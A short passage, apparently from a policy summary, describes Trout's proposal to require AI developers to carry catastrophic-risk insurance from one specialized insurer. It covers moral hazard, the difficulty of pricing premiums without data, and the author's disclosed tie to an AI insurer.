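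But insurance also makes a company less afraid of losses, and insurers who compete for customers sometimes charge too little or accept paperwork instead of real precautions. Trout therefore proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, from one specialized insurer, ideally owned jointly by the AI developers. He works for a company that insures AI, although it did not pay for the research. Nobody has good data on how often AI systems cause catastrophes, so the first premiums would be little better than guesses. However, the company would have to pay even a rough premium before the release, when it can still decide to wait.
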